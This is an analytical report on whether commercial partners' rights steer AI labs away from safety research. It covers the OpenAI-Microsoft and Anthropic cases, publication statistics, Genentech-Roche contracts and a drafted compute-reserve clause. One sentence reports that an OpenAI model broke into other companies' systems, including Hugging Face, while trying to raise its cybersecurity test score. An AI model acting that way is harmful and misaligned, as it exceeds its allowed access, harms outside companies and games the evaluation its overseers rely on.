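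The closest evidence that a partner's rights pushed a lab away from safety came from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI. She testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell didn't think this model posed a great risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful.

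Here the partner itself bypassed a safety check, which was possible because it could put OpenAI's model into its own product. The case concerns a release rather than the choice of research, but it bears on research priorities because a lab has less reason to spend six weeks testing a model if its partner may already be offering it to the public. Campbell isn't reported to have said whether OpenAI did less testing as a result. Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of Musk's company xAI. This is some defence of OpenAI's overall record, but it doesn't rebut her point about Microsoft.

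Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, reports that Musk's lawyers also argued that Altman released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. If that is true, OpenAI's chief executive was willing to skip a safety review without a partner's involvement.

Campbell said OpenAI had been "very research-focused" when she joined but had become more of a "product-focused organization", according to NeuronFeed. In late 2024, OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for artificial general intelligence. Members could look for other jobs in the company, but she found none that would let her do the work she wanted.

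A lawyer asked her whether developing AI required huge amounts of computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. If he is right, OpenAI with less money would have had no frontier models for safety research, and Microsoft should get some of the credit for the research OpenAI did because it helped fund the company.

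Even so, Altman's argument justifies raising the money but not granting commercialization rights in return. A lab like OpenAI might have raised the same amount from investors who wanted only shares, though OpenAI itself may not have had that choice in 2019, when it had little revenue.

Other witnesses criticized OpenAI's managers. Natasha McCauley, a director who had voted to fire Altman, said he resisted oversight and that the board doubted it could trust him. Murati said Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth. Sutskever said he had weighed his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

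David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified about Microsoft's deals. He said that in 2023 and again in 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer Randall Jackson replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked whether a lack of money prevented it from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer said it could have had more money. This exchange was about the price of Microsoft's rights and isn't evidence of how those rights affected the research.

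### OpenAI after Microsoft's rights loosened

The October 2025 agreement gave OpenAI more freedom to work with other companies and rent their computing power. If Microsoft's rights had been holding back long-term research, OpenAI would probably have had more room for it afterwards. But Altman declared the code red in December, and Tworek left in January. Google had released a better model in the meantime, so we can't isolate the contract's effect from the timing of these events. They do at least show that looser terms weren't enough to protect experimental work from the pressure of competing with a strong rival.

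Microsoft lost its exclusive rights in April 2026. The clearest reported change at OpenAI since then is a pause in model training, but the end of exclusivity didn't cause it. OpenAI's AI had broken into the systems of other companies, including Modal Labs and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later added that companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to prepare.

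Eight months may also be too short to show a change in research. A lab plans its large training runs and hires its teams well in advance, and outsiders learn about most projects late, if at all. The April terms didn't remove OpenAI's commercial incentives either, since it still had to pay for its computing power and give Microsoft a share of its revenue. Loosening the terms therefore doesn't support the view that Microsoft's rights were suppressing basic research, but it isn't a strong test of that view.

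### Anthropic's commitments to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause AI development. A November statement organized by the Center for AI Safety included this among its complaints and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Between those two events, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can automate AI research. On this reading, the company isn't stopping because it faces competition.

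Anthropic did slow down in some ways, announcing temporary changes to its pace of work by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions.

A larger step followed on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He did so in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", the sequel to an essay calling for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic delayed the work mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no safety or security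 incident had prompted the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the essay also says Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That reassignment may matter more for research priorities than the delay.

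Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race in which the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Although Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, he argued that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

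The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei proposed for the industry, would delay it by 126 days. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

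Anthropic's partners had reasons to dislike some of this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can't sell a model that Anthropic doesn't release, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. Their rights didn't prevent the pause. The order of events also doesn't fit the theory that conditional money pushed Anthropic away from safety. Anthropic dropped its commitments in February, a month before it agreed to funding from Google that depended partly on revenue, and it delayed training eight months after that agreement. However, the companies may already have been negotiating in February.

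This is only modest evidence of independence. Anthropic had more than $130 billion available, so it could easily afford the delay. Amazon and Google may also care more about the value of their shares in Anthropic than about a few weeks of sales. A pause that cost Anthropic a large payment from Google would be a much better test. None of the companies has disclosed whether any partner objected.

### What companies publish about safety

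*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of published work by topic. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. A language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. Strauss and colleagues credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, to avoid counting joint work twice.

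By this measure, 16% of the companies' papers dealt with safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Work on bias and ethics was far more prominent at the universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to particular risks and uses. The rates below are calculated from their totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

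| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

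(Not all of these are safety papers. Only about a quarter of the medical ones are, for example.)

Companies wrote about false statements and coding errors at twice the rate universities did, but about misinformation at only a third of the universities' rate. We would expect this pattern if companies prefer safety research that also improves their products. Paying customers are annoyed when a chatbot invents facts, whereas the victims of a phishing email usually aren't the company's customers. However, the counts are small, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words.

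Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief, common among AI researchers, that the greatest danger comes from future models acting on their own. They think this belief has drawn attention away from harm that products already cause. Leike had nearly the opposite complaint, that OpenAI was neglecting future dangers for the sake of products. Whether a lab has moved away from safety research can therefore depend on which harms that research is supposed to address.

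The data can't isolate the effect of partners' rights. Google DeepMind wrote 63% of the company papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic together wrote about 8%. The results mainly describe Google DeepMind, which Google owns, and Microsoft, which is itself a partner. They also leave out any work that companies don't publish.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a more recent count of safety papers across the field, found that the share on interpretability, which studies how models function internally, fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical area, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The paper links the change to the spread of chatbots, which created a need to attack and defend real systems.

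The number of interpretability papers almost certainly rose even though their share fell, because the main machine learning conferences accepted 26 safety papers in 2020 and 744 in 2025. The percentages for the early years are also unreliable because there were so few papers. Agent foundations probably did stagnate, since 0.6% is tiny even in a much larger field. But many of the papers came from universities, where no AI company holds the right to sell the results, so the move towards deployed systems extends beyond labs that have contracts with commercial partners.

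### Labs without an outside licence holder

Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, even though no outside company holds a licence to its work. The drop was larger than at the other institutions that Strauss and colleagues examined. They cite press reports that DeepMind may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons. They also suggest that it published less because it had changed from a pure research lab into the home of Gemini, Google's main AI product. A lab that withholds papers may still do as much basic research, but fewer people can build on its discoveries.

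In the summer of 2026, news broke that DeepMind had dissolved the team behind AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and won two of its creators a Nobel Prize. Almost a quarter of the original authors had left the company, and others had moved to Gemini-based projects or to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

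Money may have played a part in the breakup of the AlphaFold team. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had made AlphaFold available for free, which reportedly caused friction within Google because it brought in little revenue. But scientists outside the company said the team had largely solved the problem it set out to solve, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" asked Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reports that Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice-president of research, told the Financial Times that its strategy of giving each project one concrete goal had "evolved". Work on fusion and genomics is still scientific research, so this is not a clear case of a company abandoning basic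 science.

Control of the lab has also shifted. In August 2026, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive, and the lab's new head reports directly to Google's chief executive. Three engineers said the lab was losing some of its independence (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). One of them blamed the lab's weakness in coding on Google's preoccupation with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Google denied that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

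Google owns DeepMind, which gives it more power over the lab than any licence would, so it isn't a neutral comparison. DeepMind's experience shows that a lab can move towards products without an outside partner, but a partner's rights may still have an effect where they exist. Meta also owns its AI lab outright and has cut back on fundamental research. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly criticized its concentration on language models in January 2026, according to *Frontier Labs*. He had a competing approach to promote, so his criticism doesn't settle whether Meta's reasons were commercial or scientific.

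Safety practices don't closely match ownership either. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI ranked first for assessing risks, even though Microsoft had held stronger rights over it than any partner is known to have held over a rival lab. The failing grades went to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and lost its business with the Pentagon as a result. The grades measure companies' behavior, not what they study, but they give no evidence that labs without partners are safer.

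Employees of companies with very different owners describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. It says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Amazon or Microsoft could add to that pressure by rewarding whichever lab has the best model, but they would hardly need special rights to do so, since any large customer can switch to a better model.

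The best comparison would be a lab with plenty of money, no partner and no product. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 on roughly this plan, intending to release no products until it had built a safe superintelligence. A GeekWire column compares such labs to biotech firms, because both may spend years on research before earning anything. But biotech investors usually release money in stages as scientific results come in. These labs don't have to raise money that way, which should leave them unusually free to do basic and safety research.

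Outsiders can't check whether they use that freedom. The leading AI start-ups "are barely publishing their research", according to the headline of a Science article quoted by Roughly Daily. A lab without products can also choose staff and investors who already agree with its plan, so even a good record wouldn't show what would happen to OpenAI if Microsoft lost its rights. Such a lab could also face commercial pressure if its investors grow impatient or a rival seems likely to reach superintelligence first.

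## Which contract terms leave a lab free to set its own research agenda?

The two terms with the best evidence are a research budget that the partner can't redirect for several years and a final say for the lab over its own projects. But this evidence comes from university scientists and a few unusual drug companies, because nobody has compared similar labs with and without a particular clause. The longest test is Genentech, a Californian biotech firm that largely ran its own research for 19 years while the Swiss drug company Roche owned most of its shares.

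### Genentech under a majority owner

Roche bought just over half of Genentech in 1990 but let it operate in effect as a separate company, according to Oncology Pipeline's *Just how independent is Genentech?* Roche held both shares and commercialization rights, so their effects can't be separated in this case. It is still a demanding test of whether a lab can set its own research agenda, because a majority owner usually has far more power over a lab than a licence holder does.

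Genentech and Roche's *Amended and Restated Governance Agreement* (1995) limited Roche's power as an owner. Roche could nominate only two of Genentech's 13 directors until mid-1999. In electing the others, it had to split its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. Its two directors could veto large acquisitions, large disposals and most new share issues, but the list of vetoes doesn't include research.

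A separate contract covered Roche's right to sell Genentech's drugs. The 1999 version, Genentech and Roche's *Amended and Restated Agreement*, gave Roche an option to license each product outside the United States. Roche could use the option when Genentech decided to start human trials or after Phase II, and for $10 million it could wait until after Phase III. It had 60 days to decide each time. If Roche had not taken a licence by the last deadline, Genentech could sell the drug abroad through anyone.

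Genentech kept the US market and had "full autonomy" over developing its products for it. It had the same autonomy elsewhere for products Roche hadn't licensed. Once Roche licensed a product, both companies had to follow the joint development plan they had agreed.

Genentech's research did very well under these terms. In 2011 Roche's four best-selling medicines all came from Genentech and brought in 55% of Roche's drug sales, according to CHEManager's *After Roche Merger, Biotech Tail Wags Big Pharma Dog* (2012). One of the four, Rituxan, reached Genentech through a collaboration with another biotech firm, IDEC. Five of the seven drugs that one brokerage ranked as the most promising in Roche's pipeline were also Genentech's. Roche's own laboratories, meanwhile, had a series of expensive failures.

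Genentech's and Roche's laboratories had the same majority owner but different scientists and methods. Genentech worked out the biology of a disease before choosing a drug, and CHEManager reports that Roche's laboratories were starting to copy this. A partner in a hurry might well have cut that early work. Roche's terms left room for it, but they weren't the reason Genentech thought of it.

Genentech's contractual protection was also weaker than its record suggests. By July 1999 Roche had bought all of Genentech's shares and was preparing to sell about 17% of the company back to the public. Genentech and Roche's *Affiliation Agreement* (1999) allowed Roche to add directors by giving notice and contained no promise of research independence. In a later contract, Genentech and Roche (2004) described their research efforts as "independent" but did not commit to keeping them so.

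During its last ten years as a partly owned company, Genentech's freedom to set its own research agenda depended heavily on Roche choosing not to interfere. Roche had good reason not to while Genentech kept producing drugs that Roche could sell, but nobody knows what Roche would have done if Genentech had done badly for ten years.

### What changed after Roche bought the rest

In July 2008 Roche, which owned 55.9% of Genentech, offered $89 a share for the rest. It promised to run Genentech as an independent centre for research and early development, but planned to merge Genentech's late-stage development and manufacturing with its own. Roche later announced a lower offer of $86.50, and Genentech (2009) urged shareholders not to act on it yet. The companies agreed on $95 in March 2009.

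The affiliation agreement may have helped Genentech get the higher price. It required Roche to win a majority of the other shareholders' votes in any merger, or pay at least what two investment banks considered fair. The Pink Sheet's *For Roche and Genentech, What's An Agreement Between Friends?* suggested this might give Genentech some leverage. But the clause protected only the shareholders, and gave the laboratories no protection after the shareholders were paid.

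Roche mostly kept its promise at first. Genentech's scientists largely escaped the early budget cuts, according to Xconomy's *Genentech, Roche Find New Balance Three Years Post-Merger* (2012), while Roche cut 900 jobs at its own site in Nutley, New Jersey, and later decided to close it. The two research units stayed so separate that the head of Roche's unit said he talked with his Genentech colleagues more about books and movies than about science.

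Some research leaders still left Genentech. Reuters' *Top Genentech Research Exec Departing For Rockefeller University* (2010) reported that the company's second-ranking research executive was leaving for a university post. When the head of research retired a few years later, his successor said in *Mike Varney* (Mullard, 2015) that the commitment to Genentech's culture hadn't wavered.

Later changes went further. Roche and Genentech merged their partnering teams in 2018, though Genentech's *A great idea is a great idea* still describes its research group as independent. Genentech later dissolved its cancer immunology team, and the team's founder left. Oncology Pipeline presumes that Roche was behind this but gives no direct evidence. The team had also bet heavily on one drug target, so far without success. *Genentech executes another round of layoffs, with 3 VPs axed* (Dunleavy, 2026) reports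 that Genentech cut three vice presidents in June 2026 while restructuring its research group.

Any research company reorganizes in 17 years, so these events don't prove that full ownership made Genentech less independent. But the earlier contracts had two parties, and after 2009 Roche was on both sides. The simplest way for a partner to avoid every term discussed below is to buy the lab.

### The lab's final say

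Giving the lab the final say over its projects protects it from a partner that wants to pick or stop them. A short clause can do this by letting the lab alone decide which projects to start, continue and end until the partner takes a licence. Genentech's "full autonomy" and Galapagos' discretion over the programmes that Gilead hadn't licensed were both close to this.

Galapagos needed Gilead's agreement to spend $500 million on its own terms, because Gilead's option could cover drugs that Galapagos bought. Similarly, if Genentech licensed a drug from a third company, the final terms for countries outside the US had to be acceptable to Roche too. Roche therefore had a say in the drugs Genentech acquired but not in those it invented. A lab that expects to buy some of its projects should ask for a final say over those as well.

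The drawback of an option arrangement is that the lab must first fund the projects it chooses. Roche paid nothing towards an ordinary Genentech product until it took a licence, when it reimbursed half of the development costs so far. A lab with little cash couldn't have accepted those terms. The partner also keeps some influence, because it can keep declining options on the kinds of project it dislikes until the lab stops proposing them.

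### Narrow licences, and methods left outside them

A licence limited to a narrow field leaves the lab free to work outside that field and to sell that work to others. The contract can define the field with a list, as Septerna's does with its receptors. A broad phrase such as "neurological disorders" makes a dispute like the one between Alkermes and Cortex more likely.

By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, a partner with rights to only one product may push the lab harder in that product's field than a partner with a stake in all the lab's work would. A narrow licence therefore works best when the contract also limits the partner's control.

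A non-exclusive licence makes a lab less dependent on one partner to sell its product. In the drug industry, it can also make large trials harder to fund, because a partner may refuse to pay for them if a competitor can then sell the same drug. An AI lab gives up less by granting one, because its model already works when the partner begins selling it.

Partners can regain some influence over a lab through a right to negotiate first. Before signing any important licence with another company, Genentech had to negotiate with Roche for three to six months. The requirement covered "products, processes, inventions or developments", far more than the options did. The lab can refuse the partner's offer, but the negotiations delay its deals with other companies and reveal what it is working on.

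The lab can also keep its research methods out of the licence. A partner that can use every method the lab invents can build a competing product, so the lab gains less from exploratory work. Roche's licence covered know-how only if it was "specifically related" to a product, and patents only to the extent that they covered that product. A general technique for making antibodies would have stayed with Genentech.

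It isn't known whether this encouraged Genentech to do more basic research. The term is probably hardest to get when it matters most, since Lerner and Malmendier found that the harshest terms on technology were more common in alliances with no lead product. The partner can also hire the lab's scientists or learn its methods through joint work. An AI partner might learn a good deal by training its own model on the outputs of the lab's model.

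### Money that survives a failure

A partner that reviews its funding every year can discourage risky research without rejecting a project. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out which rewards lead someone to try an unproven method when a familiar one is available. The best scheme tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-term success. It also needs job security and prompt feedback, so that people don't waste years on an idea that isn't working.

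Suppose a lab has four years of funding. Its familiar method produces a useful result in half of all years. There is a one-in-four chance that a new method works, in which case it produces a useful result every year. Otherwise it never produces one. The lab can find out by trying the new method for one year, and if it fails, the lab goes back to the familiar method.

| Terms | Average reward from the familiar method | Average reward from trying the new method first |
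|---|---|---|
| Funding for all four years | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| Funding ends if the first year brings no result | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Funding for all four years, and a first-year result counts double | 2.50 | 2.38 |
| Funding for all four years, and a fourth-year result counts double | 2.50 | 2.75 |

(Each result is worth 1 to the lab.)

A lab with secure funding should try the new method. If it could lose its funding after a year, or would earn a bonus for early success, the familiar method becomes the better choice. A bonus for late success favors the new method, because a lab that has tried it is more likely to be getting results by then. The partner must commit in advance to staying, since it may well prefer to leave after a bad first year.

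Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested these ideas on biologists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit funder, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI usually appoints people for five years and renews them at least once. It funds the person, who can change projects freely. The first review is lenient, and if HHMI drops someone, it keeps paying for two more years.

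The comparison group came from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. These scientists relied mainly on NIH grants, which typically last three to five years, fund a specified project and are harder to renew after a failure. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists in their earlier publications, funding and other characteristics. They also compared scientists' work before and after appointment.

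The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work. These failures make it less likely that HHMI had simply picked rising stars. The HHMI scientists' topics also changed more after appointment, and they used newer scientific keywords.

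The effect is suspiciously large. The blog Nintil calls it "perhaps too good to be true" and questions whether the model would work beyond a small elite. HHMI scientists also had generous budgets and a prestigious title, either of which could bring more citations. Matching can't remove differences that only HHMI's judges noticed. Neither funder was a company waiting to sell a product, so the study supports long and forgiving funding but doesn't show that any particular limit on commercialization rights helps.

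A lab that can move money between projects can pursue work its funder advises against. In 1980, NIH grant reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop one of his three projects, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put most of his effort into it anyway and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. A partner with control over his budget could have stopped him.

An alliance contract could commit the partner to a fixed sum for five years, let the lab alone decide how to spend it, and require two more years of payments if the partner leaves. The lab would probably receive less money in exchange for this security. Some weak projects would also survive, as Guedj found in alliances where drug companies had committed to funding.

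A lab's managers can offset a partner's protected funding for exploratory research by cutting the lab's own spending on it. Suppose a lab spends 50 units of its own money on exploratory research and receives a protected 20 from its partner. If the lab then cuts its own contribution to 30, total exploratory spending is still 50, and the partner's money has only freed 20 units for other uses. The contract should therefore set a minimum for total exploratory spending as well as for the partner's share.

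### Payments that don't depend on revenue

A revenue target gives a lab a reason to postpone anything that delays sales. The partner can instead pay by the year, reimburse costs, or pay once an outside body approves the product. The best evidence that the choice of payment terms matters is indirect. Da Rin and colleagues found that internal drug projects did worse in Phase 2 at companies that rewarded executives for progress.

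Roche's reimbursement of Genentech had no sales target, but it shows the losses a lab may have to bear in return for choosing its own projects. Suppose a drug costs $100 million to the end of Phase II and another $200 million in Phase III. If Roche took its licence after Phase II, it would pay $50 million for past work and 75% of the later costs, or $200 million in total. If it waited until after Phase III, it would pay the same $200 million plus the $10 million fee, part of which it could recover. But if Roche waited and the drug failed in Phase III, Roche would lose only the fee, and Genentech, which had chosen the project freely, would bear nearly all of the loss.

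A cap on the revenue share is harder to classify. Once the lab has paid the full amount, the partner has less to gain from further sales and less reason to press for them. But the lab then keeps all of its additional product income. In the earlier example with 100 units of effort, a partner's half share moved the lab to 80 units of exploratory work, and the lab would go back to 50 units once a cap ended that share.

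A cap therefore protects the lab's agenda from the partner's pressure but not from the lab's own commercial interest. The partner may ask for a higher percentage in return. It may also have other reasons to want sales, such as shares in the lab, which a cap doesn't affect.

### End dates and additional partners

An end date limits how long the lab's new work falls under the partner's rights. Roche's options were due to expire on 25 October 2015, but Roche would have kept its options on drugs that had entered human trials and not yet completed Phase II. Without an extension like this, a lab could delay a trial for a few months to keep the drug for itself. A long extension defeats the purpose of the end date, because it can cover most of the lab's work in progress when the main term ends.

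Roche bought the rest of Genentech six years before the expiry date, so the case can't show whether expiry would have changed anything. In theory, an approaching end date makes the partner impatient for products it can still sell and the lab more interested in research that will yield results later.

Having several partners lets a lab refuse one of them. A lab that earns 90% of its revenue through one partner can hardly risk a quarrel, but a lab that earns 30% through each of three partners might survive losing one. OpenAI ended Microsoft's exclusivity two months after announcing a deal with Amazon, which fits this reasoning but is only one case.

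Managing several alliances takes time, and each partner will pay less if it has to share. Having several partners also doesn't protect a lab's research agenda when they all want the same thing. For example, three cloud companies that sell the same model would all want it ready sooner.

### Freedom to publish

Publishing matters to a lab's agenda because basic research often earns the lab nothing except a reputation. If a partner can keep results secret, the lab loses that reward. Publishing also helps a lab recruit. An analyst at the Swiss bank Vontobel told CHEManager that everybody wanted to go to Genentech and "write a paper".

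A reasonable publication clause gives the partner 60 days to apply for patents and remove its own confidential information, after which the lab may publish. It should allow only one review per paper, or each new draft will restart the 60 days. It should also define confidential information as what the partner supplied, so that the partner can't call the lab's findings confidential.

The evidence is more about delays in publishing than about which subjects labs choose to study. Blumenthal and colleagues' survey linked company ties to delayed publication, but delay was more strongly linked to a scientist's own stake in a product. Publishing also lets competitors learn what the lab has found. An AI lab would need a contract exception that lets it withhold safety findings that could help an attacker.

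### A clause that reserves computing power for safety

An AI lab's research budget is largely a budget of chips, so a protected budget has to cover them. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but didn't specify how much the team would get each year. The following draft is invented, and its 10% is only an example:

A contract could protect a lab's safety research by requiring the lab to use at least 10% of its computing power for it each quarter. The total would include all processing time the lab owns or rents, for any purpose, adjusted for the speed of each chip. At least half of this reserve would have to go to projects that no product team has requested and no planned release requires. The partner could not redirect the reserve, or suspend it because the lab had missed a revenue or delivery target. The lab would have to register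 each project, and the harm it addresses, before work begins, and routine product tuning would not count. Once a year, an independent auditor would check the records, and outside researchers would review a random sample of projects. The lab would have to make up any shortfall within two quarters. A non-profit body named in the contract could enforce the clause against either company.

The first paragraph measures all computing because a narrower base is easy to shrink. Suppose a lab has 1,000 units, with 400 for research and 600 for customers. If the reserve were 10% of research computing, moving 100 units to customers would cut it from 40 to 30. Under the draft, which counts all 1,000 units, the reserve stays at 100. The adjustment for speed stops the lab from meeting its obligation with old chips, which Superalignment reportedly received.

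Relabelling product work as safety research is the hardest problem, because safety research can also improve a product. A rule that excluded everything useful to a product would penalize researchers whose safety work succeeded. The draft therefore allows such work to fill up to half of the required reserve and classifies each project by its purpose at the start. A product manager could still ask a safety researcher to propose a project that a launch needs, so reviewers should ask whether the lab would have done the work without the launch.

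The audit borrows from Genentech and Roche's contract, which let Genentech have Roche's sales records checked once a year to verify its royalties. Genentech paid for the check unless Roche had underpaid by 5% or more, in which case Roche paid. Roche's own auditor examined the records, which is a poor model for a clause that depends on judgement.

Suppose the lab reports 104 units of safety research and the reviewers reject 14 as product tuning. The lab has then supplied 90 of the required 100 units and owes another 10. Under Genentech's 5% threshold, it would also pay for the audit.

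An outside enforcer is necessary because the lab and its partner may both prefer not to complain. Genentech checked Roche's figures because it stood to receive the money. A lab that neglects safety research to launch sooner won't report itself, and a partner that sells the product may welcome the earlier launch.

For a lab that spends $10 billion a year on computing, the reserve would take up about $1 billion worth of capacity. A partner that rents out the chips earns the same whatever the lab uses them for, so it might accept the clause more readily than a partner that only sells the model. But it could still weaken the clause by delivering new chips late. The lab could also waste the reserved computing time on pointless experiments, since an audit of computing use can't measure whether the research is any good.

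### The terms ranked by evidence

| Term | Strength of evidence | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year budget the partner can't redirect | Moderate | Azoulay and colleagues' comparison of HHMI and NIH scientists | The lab can cut its own spending in response |
| Lab's final say over projects | Limited | Genentech's record from 1990 to 2009 | Rights over acquired projects can undermine it, as at Galapagos |
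| Payments not tied to revenue | Limited and indirect | Manso's theory and Da Rin and colleagues' study of executive pay | The lab may carry more of the risk |
| Several partners | Limited | OpenAI's renegotiation with Microsoft | Partners may all want the same thing |
| Freedom to publish | Limited | Surveys of company-funded scientists | Protects results more than choice of subject |
| Narrow or non-exclusive licence | Weak | Genentech kept the US market | A right to negotiate first can widen it |
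| Research methods outside the licence | Weak | Genentech's contract, with no test of its effect | The partner can learn the methods in other ways |
| End date | Very weak | Theory only | Extensions, or purchase of the lab |
| Cap on revenue share | Very weak | Theory, which points both ways | The lab's own interest in sales grows |
| Reserved computing power | Untested | OpenAI's experience with a vague promise | Relabelling and wasted capacity |

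## Can a contract stop a partner from shelving a lab's work?

A contract can leave a partner worse off for shelving a lab's work and give the lab a way to take the work back, but it can't make an unwilling partner develop it well. The lab's two main protections are the partner's obligation to develop the project diligently and the return of rights to the lab if the partner stops.

A lab needs both a diligence obligation, which requires the partner to keep developing the product, and a clause that returns the lab's rights if the partner stops. A partner that may end the alliance at will can escape the diligence obligation by leaving, so the lab then depends on the return clause. But if the rights return only when the partner formally stops, the partner can keep them by running one small study a year. The lab then needs the diligence obligation to show that the partner has in effect given up.

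### What counts as a reasonable effort

Some diligence obligations are precise, such as starting a trial by June 2028. Others require only "commercially reasonable efforts", which a contract can define in two main ways. Troutman Pepper's *Chancery Addresses “Commercially Reasonable Efforts” Clauses* (2024) distinguishes inward-facing clauses, which compare the partner's effort with its own usual practice, from outward-facing clauses, which compare it with what similar companies do.

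Suppose finishing a drug costs the partner 30 and gives it a 50% chance of earning 100. The partner would expect to gain 20, but it must also pay the lab 50 if the drug succeeds, so it expects to lose 5.

| Effort the contract requires | Can the partner stop? |
|---|---|
| Its usual effort on its own drugs, where it drops any with an expected gain below 30 | Yes |
| The usual effort of similar companies, which continue if they expect to gain at least 10 | No |
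| The effort of a reasonable company in its position, counting what it owes the lab | Yes |

(The first two rows compare gains before any payment to the lab.)

Three disputes in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, show how much a contract's wording matters. In each, the former shareholders of a small company sued its buyer over milestone payments they never received.

### Himawan v. Cephalon

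In 2010 the drug company Cephalon bought Ception, whose main asset was reslizumab, an antibody against inflammation. Cephalon paid $250 million and promised up to $200 million more if regulators approved the drug for asthma, and up to another $200 million if they approved it for a disease of the oesophagus. The contract gave Cephalon "complete discretion" over development but required it to make the effort that a company with similar resources and expertise would make, taking the cost into account.

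The oesophagus trial, in 228 children and teenagers, failed before Cephalon bought Ception, because patients on a placebo also reported improvement. Cephalon hired former Ception employees and took three proposals to the FDA, which rejected them all. Cephalon gave up in 2011 after spending more than $7.5 million. Teva, which bought Cephalon that year, spent about $1 billion on the asthma drug and paid the sellers the full $200 million for it, but never restarted the oesophagus project.

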